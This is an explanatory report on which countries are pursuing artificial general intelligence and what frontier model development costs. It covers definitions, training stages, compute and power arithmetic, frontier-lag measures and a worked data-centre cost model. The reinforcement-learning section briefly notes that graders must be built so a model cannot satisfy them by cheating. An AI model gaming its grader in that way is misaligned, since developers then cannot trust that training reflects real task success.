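# Which countries are pursuing artificial general intelligence, and how they can afford it

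## What AGI is and what it takes to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to particular tasks, like a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. An early definition of AGI, from a 1997 text on international security, covers systems that could take over almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, as quoted by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For years, the term was used mainly by a small group of researchers whom many of their colleagues thought eccentric. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, it has since "gripped Silicon Valley" and steered trillions of dollars in investment.

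Several companies now say they intend to build AGI. Building it takes so many specialised chips, so much electricity and such scarce expertise that only some countries can host the work. To identify which countries are trying, and how they pay for it, one first has to know what would count as AGI and what resources it takes to build.

### Three definitions and one model

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the published ones differ considerably. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included its definition in its 2018 Charter. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted a definition that testers could score AI systems against. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle-like tests for AI systems, restates its definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

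| Whose definition | An AGI can... | How one might check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with a high degree of autonomy | Compare it with paid workers, job by job |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Adapt the tests that psychologists give to people: ten abilities, each worth 10% |
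| ARC Prize | "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | Put it in unfamiliar situations and count the steps it needs |

Each row leads to a different verdict on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but the September model started the argument over AGI. At its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company is not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's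 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, then compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

To count as AGI under the Charter's definition, Astra would have to do most paid work better than people do. In OpenAI's own figures, which the AGI Society collected, Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a desktop computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (jobs done by typing commands) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A typical employee might score below 41.4% on the same tasks, but that score is far from evidence that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, much of which isn't done on a computer. These scores change quickly, though. TecAdmin reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 53.9% on AutomationBench in a table that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published in November.

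Astra comes much closer to AGI under ARC Prize's definition. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. These results very nearly meet the definition as worded, but ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed mechanics and closed goals, so success at them doesn't show how a system would cope with the open-ended real world.

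Astra's score on the psychologists' scale is unknown, because Hendrycks and colleagues published scores only for two older OpenAI models, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories, such as remembering on Friday something it learned on Monday. Each ability carries a tenth of the total, so a model with that gap cannot score above 90%, however well it does elsewhere. The scale also leaves out specialised professional know-how and physical skill, and its scores do not directly predict automation. A system could therefore reach 100% and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

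Some definitions are looser still, and others are stricter. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recounts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions limited to "cognitive tasks" leave out physical ones such as moving about. If those count, AGI looks distant. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, complained in November 2026 that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a business professor, uses a standard in between, requiring only that AI match most human experts at most intellectual work done on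 a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, with gaps in odd places.

For judging countries the looser sense common in policy writing will do. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, takes AGI to mean systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. It also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. If so, there may never be a day on which anyone can announce that a country has it, whereas the attempt leaves traces: stated aims, data centres, trained models, bills. (Language adds a difficulty of its own, since translators dispute whether the usual Chinese term means AGI or merely general-purpose AI.)

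Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. Segal also reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the top AI companies think it could come within three to five years if present trends hold, but that other researchers doubt it. Musser separates an AI's breadth from its level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People now constantly blur the two. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers) with the help of the company's Claude model, Elon Musk replied that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV reported the proof as fact, but *Urgent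 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by the openly opinionated outlet Common Dreams, describes it as a claim that nobody has yet verified. The article also says that President Trump uses "superintelligence" as another word for AI, so an American official who uses the term may simply mean AI.

### How companies make a general-purpose model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best anyone has built. It begins as an enormous collection of numbers, called parameters, whose values are more or less random. Training changes these values in two main stages until the model does something useful. Someone then has to run the trained model.

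The first stage is pre-training. Engineers gather a vast amount of text, cut it into short pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), and train the model to predict the next token. Given "The capital of Canada is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then compares this prediction with the real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to make "Ottawa" more likely. These small adjustments accumulate over trillions of tokens. To predict well, the model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar, which is why Agüera y Arcas regards next-word prediction as a special sort of task, according to Musser.

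Pre-training needs many chips because each small adjustment to the model takes an immense amount of arithmetic, and no single chip can hold the whole model or finish in a reasonable time. Tens of thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks or months, exchanging results many times a minute. All the electricity they use ends up as heat, so the site needs more electricity for cooling. People matter just as much. Researchers choose the data and the design of the model, and test both in small runs before committing a whole data centre to a large one. Engineers keep the machines going when parts fail, which happens constantly in a system of that size. Companies accept all this because of scaling laws. In Segal's summary, a model's performance improves at predictable rates as the model, its data and its computing power grow, though nobody knows how long that will continue.

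A freshly pre-trained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or finish jobs. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or software that must pass a set of checks. A grader (another program, sometimes a person) scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to a good score more likely next time. Much of the spending on chips and electricity goes to the attempts themselves, because the model has to write out many full solutions to the same problem, and most of them teach it little. Skilled people are needed to invent thousands of tasks and build graders that the model cannot satisfy by cheating. Developers also work on alignment, the effort to make a model follow its makers' intentions and limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research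 and large investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

After a model is trained, running it for users is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but each token of the answer requires another pass through the model's parameters, and a popular service does this for millions of people at all hours. The demand is large enough to justify its own hardware. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google introduced one chip for large-scale training and a separate one for inference. Skilled engineers can also reduce the computing that inference needs. In ARC Prize's trials, software that preserved Astra's reasoning between moves cut the number of tokens it used by 49% across the games it solved both with and without the software.

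Where a model runs depends on whether its owner publishes the parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machines, so a country can use it without having trained it. The strongest models are often closed, meaning users can reach them only by sending requests to the company's service. All eight major releases that TecAdmin lists for November 2026 are closed. Developers also have to keep building new models to stay near the frontier. By TecAdmin's dates, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A developer that wants to keep up has to keep paying for all three stages at once and run them on the same stock of chips.

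### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Analysts measure the computation used to train AI models in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) of them a second at the precision common in training. A person doing one calculation a second without stopping would need about 32 million years to match one second of the chip's work.

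A rule of thumb connects FLOP to the size of a model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out the corrections. Many recent models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and only that part counts. A hypothetical model that uses a trillion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or roughly 10<sup>26</sup>. A hundred thousand H100s at full speed would finish in under twelve days. Real clusters reach perhaps a third to a half of full speed, because chips sit idle waiting for data and for each other, so the run would take about a month. Reinforcement learning and the trial runs require additional computation.

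Few data centres still consist only of H100s, so analysts add up a mixed stock by converting every chip into H100-equivalents. A newer chip that does three times the work of an H100 counts as three. Some chips are fast at arithmetic but slow at fetching numbers from memory, which matters a good deal for inference, so two careful analysts can reach different totals for the same chips depending on how they measure work.

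Companies describe the size of data centres in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about what half a million electric kettles use at once, and a data centre may draw that much day and night. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or roughly double that including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a gigawatt would supply about 700,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same gigawatt supports more H100-equivalents. Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power therefore requires knowing which chips it contains.

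### What companies do and what governments do

Companies build the leading models. All eight on TecAdmin's November list came from four firms, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba in China. Segal contrasts this with the last half century, when public money drove work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. He reports that US federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States was more than $109 billion in 2024. The years differ, and the private figure covers far more than frontier models. Governments fund university research, which also trains the specialists companies hire. They provide land, permits and connections to the power grid, and sometimes the power itself. They also buy AI services, including for their armies, and write the rules for AI products.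 Some, above all the United States, restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to rivals, a practice known as export controls.

None of this necessarily puts a government in charge. Segal describes how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. The people who understood the model best worked for Anthropic.

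## How to tell whether a country is pursuing AGI

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows why a sentence like "the United States is pursuing AGI" is hard to check. A country contains a government, companies, universities and the local offices of foreign firms, and one of them may chase AGI while the others ignore it or object. Four smaller questions are easier to answer:

1. Does anyone there aim at AGI?
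2. Does anyone there train models near the frontier?
3. Is anyone spending money on it, or only announcing money?
4. Who controls the work?

A single company can be enough to answer yes to the questions about a country's aims and models, even if the government is unaware of it. But the answers are only strong evidence together, because anyone can register a firm with "AGI" in its name, and an expensive data centre may run only a foreign company's models.

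### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, made the first serious attempts to list every AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, with headquarters in 23 countries and some presence in 37. The United States led 32, China five, Britain four, and Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland three each, while Germany and Israel led none.

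The researchers went through the AGI field's own journal and conference papers, project websites and news articles, and searched Google, Crunchbase (a database of start-ups) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code). They counted a project as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a blog post. They assigned each project to the country where its leaders worked and listed partner countries separately. Most of the growth in the count since 2017 came from a wider search, which also found 70 projects for 2017. Because the researchers searched mainly in English and used only public information, they called their count of 72 projects a lower bound.

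Neither list describes the field any more, mainly because of what the surveys left out. Fitzgerald and her co-authors excluded groups that worked only on deep learning (training large neural networks, as all of today's leading developers do) unless the group said it was trying to build AGI. Otherwise, deep learning groups would have greatly outnumbered the rest. That was a reasonable choice in 2020, but deep learning then became the main route to general-purpose models. Alibaba is missing from the 72, and Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral did not exist yet.

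The surveys also measured a project's size mostly by its staff and ignored computing power. About 50 full-time staff were enough to put a project in the largest class, so OpenAI was grouped with the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate a brain. A hobbyist's GitHub page added as much to a country's total as DeepMind did. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that AGI might come from anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources". Few people would write that now, given what recent data centres cost.

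The researchers found no large government AGI project anywhere, and only two projects entirely inside a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Presidents were already giving speeches about AI by then, and the researchers' warning that such interest does not imply any work on AGI still holds.

### Does anyone there aim at AGI?

The best evidence is a written commitment to AGI from someone who can direct staff and money towards it. OpenAI's Charter is one. A share prospectus in which a company says it is building AGI would be another, and so would a budget law that names AGI as its purpose. A researcher's remark at a conference is much weaker evidence, and a line on a product page is weaker still. Government texts need to be read in the original language, with attention to what officials there usually mean by their terms.

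Claims about pursuing AGI can be misleading. Fitzgerald and colleagues found so many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no further work on it that they moved these projects to a separate appendix. A laboratory can also build the most general system it can afford without ever using the term AGI.

A national AI strategy is very weak evidence that a country is pursuing AGI, because nearly half the world's states have one and almost all of those analysed promise to support research. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) searched 205 states and found that 95 had a strategy by the end of 2025, up from 49 at the end of 2020. Another 30 governments were drafting one. Of the 74 strategies whose contents were analysed, 71 promised support for national AI research.

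National AI strategies are still worth reading for their specific commitments. If a strategy names a model to build or a number of chips to buy, a reader can check whether that happened. Many governments have updated their strategies, and the newer versions give more weight to computing power and to data under national control. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory is a good place to start. Faveri and Bhasin report that it covers over 1,000 policy initiatives from more than 70 jurisdictions.

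### Does anyone there train models near the frontier?

A country can be counted as near the frontier if its best model is no more than about a year behind the best in the world. The lag is the time since any model in the world first reached the country's current highest score on a chosen index.

The one-year limit is a judgement call. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. With a six-month limit, China would therefore move in and out of the group repeatedly. A two-year limit would include developers who only follow methods that others published long ago.

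The lag is only meaningful if old and new models share a scale, and they rarely take the same tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets round this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − d)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, so two models that have no test in common can still be compared through others that overlap with both. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

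At the end of 2025, the index gave these results:

| Country | Best model | Released | Score | Earlier US model at about that level | Lag at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | none | 0 |
| China | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 (146.8) | about 8 months |
| France | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (134.1) | about 14 months |

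China passes this test and France fails it, though France would have passed in May, when Mistral was only about seven months behind the leaders. If Medium 3 was still the best French model in December, France stopped passing only because the leaders' models kept improving.

The result also depends on whether one counts from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. Counting from the announcement would put China just over a year behind, outside the limit. The release date is the better choice because Epoch AI scored the version released in April. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, so a one-point difference means little.

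Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on new releases, covers more recent models. Its Intelligence Index averages nine tests, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index in late October 2026. In early November, the company also ranked 15 selected models in six professional fields, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first in all six. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind it in strategy and operations, six in finance and 15 in engineering.

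All 15 models that Artificial Analysis showed were American or Chinese. That is suggestive, but Artificial Analysis chose which models to show, and it left out Mistral Large 4, which it had tested only days before.

A gap in points doesn't show how far behind a country is in time, but a chart in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* can be used to measure this. It plots the best model from each country over time on a second scale, the Progress Index, which also uses item response theory. A country's lag is the horizontal distance from the end of its line back to the point where the leader's line was at the same height.

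Intelligence Index scores are comparable only within the same version. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0, while Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 63 on version 4.1.1 in August. The 37-point difference is meaningless because Artificial Analysis changed the tests between versions. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares scores from one version, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 and the two best Chinese open-weight models at 54.

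According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index consists mainly of text tasks in English, with performance in 16 languages measured separately. A Korean or Emirati model built for local users may therefore look weaker on the index than it is in the local language. Press coverage is a good source of candidates to look up, but it doesn't replace a score. For example, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) credits South Korea and the United Arab Emirates with "top-tier models" and presents Canada's Cohere as a direct competitor of OpenAI in the business market.

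Some measures make the race look closer than others do. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March, as MeriTalk reports. Stanford was comparing Arena scores, according to Rogelberg (2026). Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the leaders' ratings are around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena scores measure how pleasant chatbots are to use, but they are much weaker evidence of whether both models can finish a hard piece of engineering, which matters more for AGI.

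Another method is to count models. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That threshold is now low. A thousand H100s could reach it in a little over a day at full speed, and it is about a thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that a large training run takes. A country's presence on the chart therefore means that someone there can train a respectable model, at a cost of perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. A high count may come from many modest models, with no outstanding one among them.

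In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the computing power for the models on Epoch AI's list of notable systems, up to August 2026, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Poleg could include only models with a published estimate, and Epoch AI has none for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the American share is probably too low.

Whichever list one uses, it helps to check that the developer did the pre-training. A company can download an open-weight model from abroad, train it a little further on local texts and release it as a national model. The result may score well, but mostly because of the original developer's work. A technical report that describes the training data and gives the FLOP used is good evidence that the company trained the model from scratch.

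### Is anyone spending money, or only announcing it?

Governments often announce AI spending years before it happens, and the totals tend to include money from other sources. Suppose a minister announces $10 billion for AI over five years, with $7 billion to come from private partners who haven't signed anything. The state has promised $600 million a year, and it hasn't spent any of that until someone orders chips or starts construction.

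A leader can promote AI without a government AGI project to match. Vladimir Putin called AI "the future" in 2017, but in 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found only three AGI projects led from Russia, none of them inside the government.

Audited accounts, signed contracts and delivered chips are good evidence of spending. Listed companies report their capital expenditure every quarter, and the *AI Trends* page charts it for the largest technology firms. For countries whose companies publish little, customs records help. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* links to a database that combines these records with figures on domestic chip production. By its estimate, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in all other countries.

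Private investment totals are an unreliable way to compare countries' pursuit of AGI because they cover the whole AI industry. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford figures reported by MeriTalk. Much of it went to firms that will never train a frontier model. CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that investors funded 1,953 new American AI companies that year. The Chinese total is too low because it leaves out the state's guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

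### Who controls the work?

Whoever controls a laboratory's work can decide what it trains next and can stop the work. Control depends on who holds the majority of votes, who appoints the board, who owns the chips and the model's parameters, and which government can give the company orders. Company registers and annual reports contain most of this information, which can't be inferred from the laboratory's address or its founders' nationality.

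Britain is the standard example of how sorting AI models by country can mislead. It ties for first in the world in the Epoch AI table because Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which built the model, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Methods for counting such cases vary. The 2020 survey assigned a project to the country where its leaders worked. Our World in Data adds a model to the total of every country involved, while Poleg divides the model's computing power equally among them. These are all defensible ways to record where people do the research, but a table of who controls it should list Google, with Britain noted as the host.

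A large data centre does not necessarily mean that its host country is pursuing AGI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a large site in a country without a frontier laboratory may well belong to one of them.

The answer should name the controller: the state, a domestic company or a foreign one.

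### Putting the answers together

A country is pursuing AGI in the full sense if a developer under domestic control aims to build it, trains models near the frontier and is spending the money needed. If a foreign company controls that work, the country is hosting the pursuit. If a domestic developer has the aim and is spending the money, but its best model is more than a year behind the frontier, the country is trailing. A country with a strategy, subsidies and data centres but no developer aiming at AGI is building an AI industry, which may be the wiser use of its money.

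Every verdict needs a date because a country's status can change quickly, as France's did when it crossed the limit in 2025. The lag column should give a number of months, and the spending column should give the money already spent, with the year.

| Country | Who aims at AGI | Lag of best home-trained model | Money spent | Who controls the work | Verdict and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | | | | | |
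| China | | | | | |
| France | | | | | |
| Germany | | | | | |
| Other EU members | | | | | |
| Canada | | | | | |
| Britain | | | | | |
| United Arab Emirates | | | | | |
| Saudi Arabia | | | | | |
| Japan | | | | | |
| South Korea | | | | | |
| India | | | | | |

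## How to work out what an attempt costs

The "Money spent" column is the hardest to fill in, because people mean different things by the cost of an AI model. Some mean the final training run, the weeks of computing that produce the finished model. Others mean the whole research programme, which also includes staff, trial runs and failed experiments. Still others mean the data centres, including their chips, buildings and power connections.

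These costs overlap. A developer pays for the final run out of its research budget, and much of that budget is rent for chips in a data centre. Adding all three together counts the same chips several times.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. Its technical report contains the whole calculation:

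2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 rent per chip-hour = $5.576 million

The chips were 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to satisfy US export controls. The same report states that the resulting figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Many commentators took it for the price of building a frontier model, which DeepSeek never claimed it was.

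The figure also excludes salaries and the full cost of buying or renting the chips. If each H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, not counting servers, cables or a building. The run lasted about eight weeks, but a developer that wants to make another model also needs chips for the other 44 weeks of the year. Renting the same cluster for a full year at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $36 million, more than six times the reported figure.

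DeepSeek's figure is still useful as a price per unit of computation. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek paid about $5.3 million for that part of the training. At the same price, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $160 million.

Outsiders can only estimate the cost of the final training runs for the leading American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training for several of their largest models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Growth in cost is a little easier to estimate. The computation used in the largest language model runs has grown four- to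 fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though data on closed models are thin after early 2025. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the cost of these runs has grown three- to fourfold a year.

### The programme behind the model

Company accounts are the best evidence of what a whole programme costs. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before its planned public share sale. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

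Most of that money did not go to serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks the total down:

- $2.38 billion for running Claude for paying customers
- at most an estimated $640 million for free users
- at least an estimated $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models

Only the first of these numbers comes from Anthropic. The company runs all its work on one shared stock of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides them between training and research, so readers can't work out the cost of one final run from the 335 pages.

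Spending on compute is still rising fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI. Josh You puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year.

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Its total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to audited accounts that OpenAI did not publish itself. The writer Ed Zitron reported the accounts and the Financial Times verified them, as capefearadvisors explains in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Compute was therefore just under half of what OpenAI spent. The rest shouldn't all be counted as research costs, because a company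 with hundreds of millions of users also pays for things like advertising and customer support.

### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that goes to chips, servers and networks, and the other $14 billion to land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

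When a company describes a one-gigawatt data centre, the figure may cover only the servers or the whole site. Cooling and other overheads also use power, so a site that draws one gigawatt in total has less than a gigawatt of servers and costs closer to $30 billion. Two accurate reports of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre can therefore differ by $14 billion.

In March 2025 the leading site was Colossus, which Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. It had 200,000 chips, used 300 megawatts and contained $7 billion of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If the trend up to then continued, the leading site in 2030 would have two million chips, need nine gigawatts and contain $200 billion of hardware, with the hardware cost nearly doubling every year. Computing capacity grows faster than cost because each generation of chips does more work per dollar. The computing capacity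 of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Extrapolating either trend assumes that power and money don't run short.

### A worked example: one gigawatt for one year

Dividing the price of each purchase by the number of years it lasts gives its yearly cost. At Epoch AI's prices, a site with one gigawatt of server power costs $6 billion a year for the hardware and about $0.9 billion a year for the buildings, assuming that the chips, servers and networks last five years and the buildings last 15.

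The next cost is electricity. A year has 8,760 hours and a gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so the servers use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours if they run at full power all year. Epoch AI uses a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average for industrial customers in the American states where companies build data centres. At that price, the electricity costs $0.73 billion a year.

A thousand staff at $150,000 each, probably a generous guess, would add $0.15 billion. Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, also treats staff as a negligible cost in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, but his headcount of eight to ten people for a 20-gigawatt complex looks like a mistake.

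Dividing by the lifetime treats money as free, which it isn't. A company that borrows $30 billion pays interest, and one that uses its own $30 billion gives up whatever else it could have earned with it. Analysts allow for this with a capital recovery factor:

yearly cost = purchase price × r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and n is the life of the equipment in years. Epoch AI calculates a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. Each dollar spent on servers therefore costs 24 cents a year, instead of the 20 cents you get by dividing it evenly over five years.

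| Item | Simple division | $bn a year | With the cost of capital | $bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, networks | $30bn ÷ 5 years | 6.0 | $30bn × 0.24 | 7.2 |
| Buildings, cooling, land | $14bn ÷ 15 years | 0.9 | $14bn × 0.13 | 1.8 |
| Electricity | 8.76bn kWh × $0.0834 | 0.7 | the same | 0.7 |
| Staff | 1,000 × $150,000 | 0.15 | the same | 0.15 |
| **Total** | | **7.8** | | **9.9** |

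The hardware is about three-quarters of the bill either way, and electricity is less than a tenth. Free electricity would save the owner $0.7 billion a year. If the chips became obsolete after four years instead of five, spreading their cost evenly over their life would add $1.5 billion a year. Even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Rasgon uses, electricity comes to $1.3 billion a year. So cheap power gives a country a smaller advantage than it may seem, but being able to supply a gigawatt soon is a real advantage, because utilities and turbine makers can't keep up with demand.

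Cheap construction saves about as little. Building a 400-megawatt site, without its chips, costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. At those prices, building a gigawatt site in China would save $4 billion, or less than $0.3 billion a year over 15 years.

In Epoch AI's own model, such a site costs $8.5 billion a year. The model uses newer prices for some items and assumes that the servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average. The annual total would be about $13 billion if the hardware lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Nobody knows yet which is closer to the truth, because the H100 dates only from 2022 and a chip can still work long after newer ones have made it uneconomic.

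In the same example, a very large final training run that occupied the entire site for 100 days would cost roughly 100/365 of the yearly total, or between $2.3 billion and $2.7 billion.

### The entry price

The entry price is the annual cost of continuing to train models no more than about a year behind the best ones. One way to estimate it is from the resources a leading developer used for research a year ago.

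Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI memo that Epoch AI cites. A rival's memo is not ideal evidence, but Epoch AI's own estimate of Anthropic's chips roughly agrees with it. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If the share was similar at the end of 2025, the company had about 0.9 gigawatts for that work. One gigawatt is therefore a reasonable size for a developer that wants to be a year behind.

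Owning that gigawatt costs $8.5 billion to $9.9 billion a year, and renting it costs more. OpenAI, which rents most of its compute, went from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. It paid about $16 billion for an average of perhaps 1.25 gigawatts, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt. A thousand researchers and engineers at $1 million each would add $1 billion. The entry price is therefore roughly $10 billion to $14 billion a year, and **$12 billion a year** is a fair estimate for late 2026.

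Anthropic's actual spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 also ran at about $12 billion a year. The match is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check, because the figure for the site's size also came from Anthropic.

The estimate could easily be too high. Anthropic was among the leading developers throughout 2025, yet its cloud bill that year was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. That bill, about $7 billion, covered both research and serving customers. A frugal developer might manage on half the entry price, and one that builds on other companies' open-weight models needs far less.

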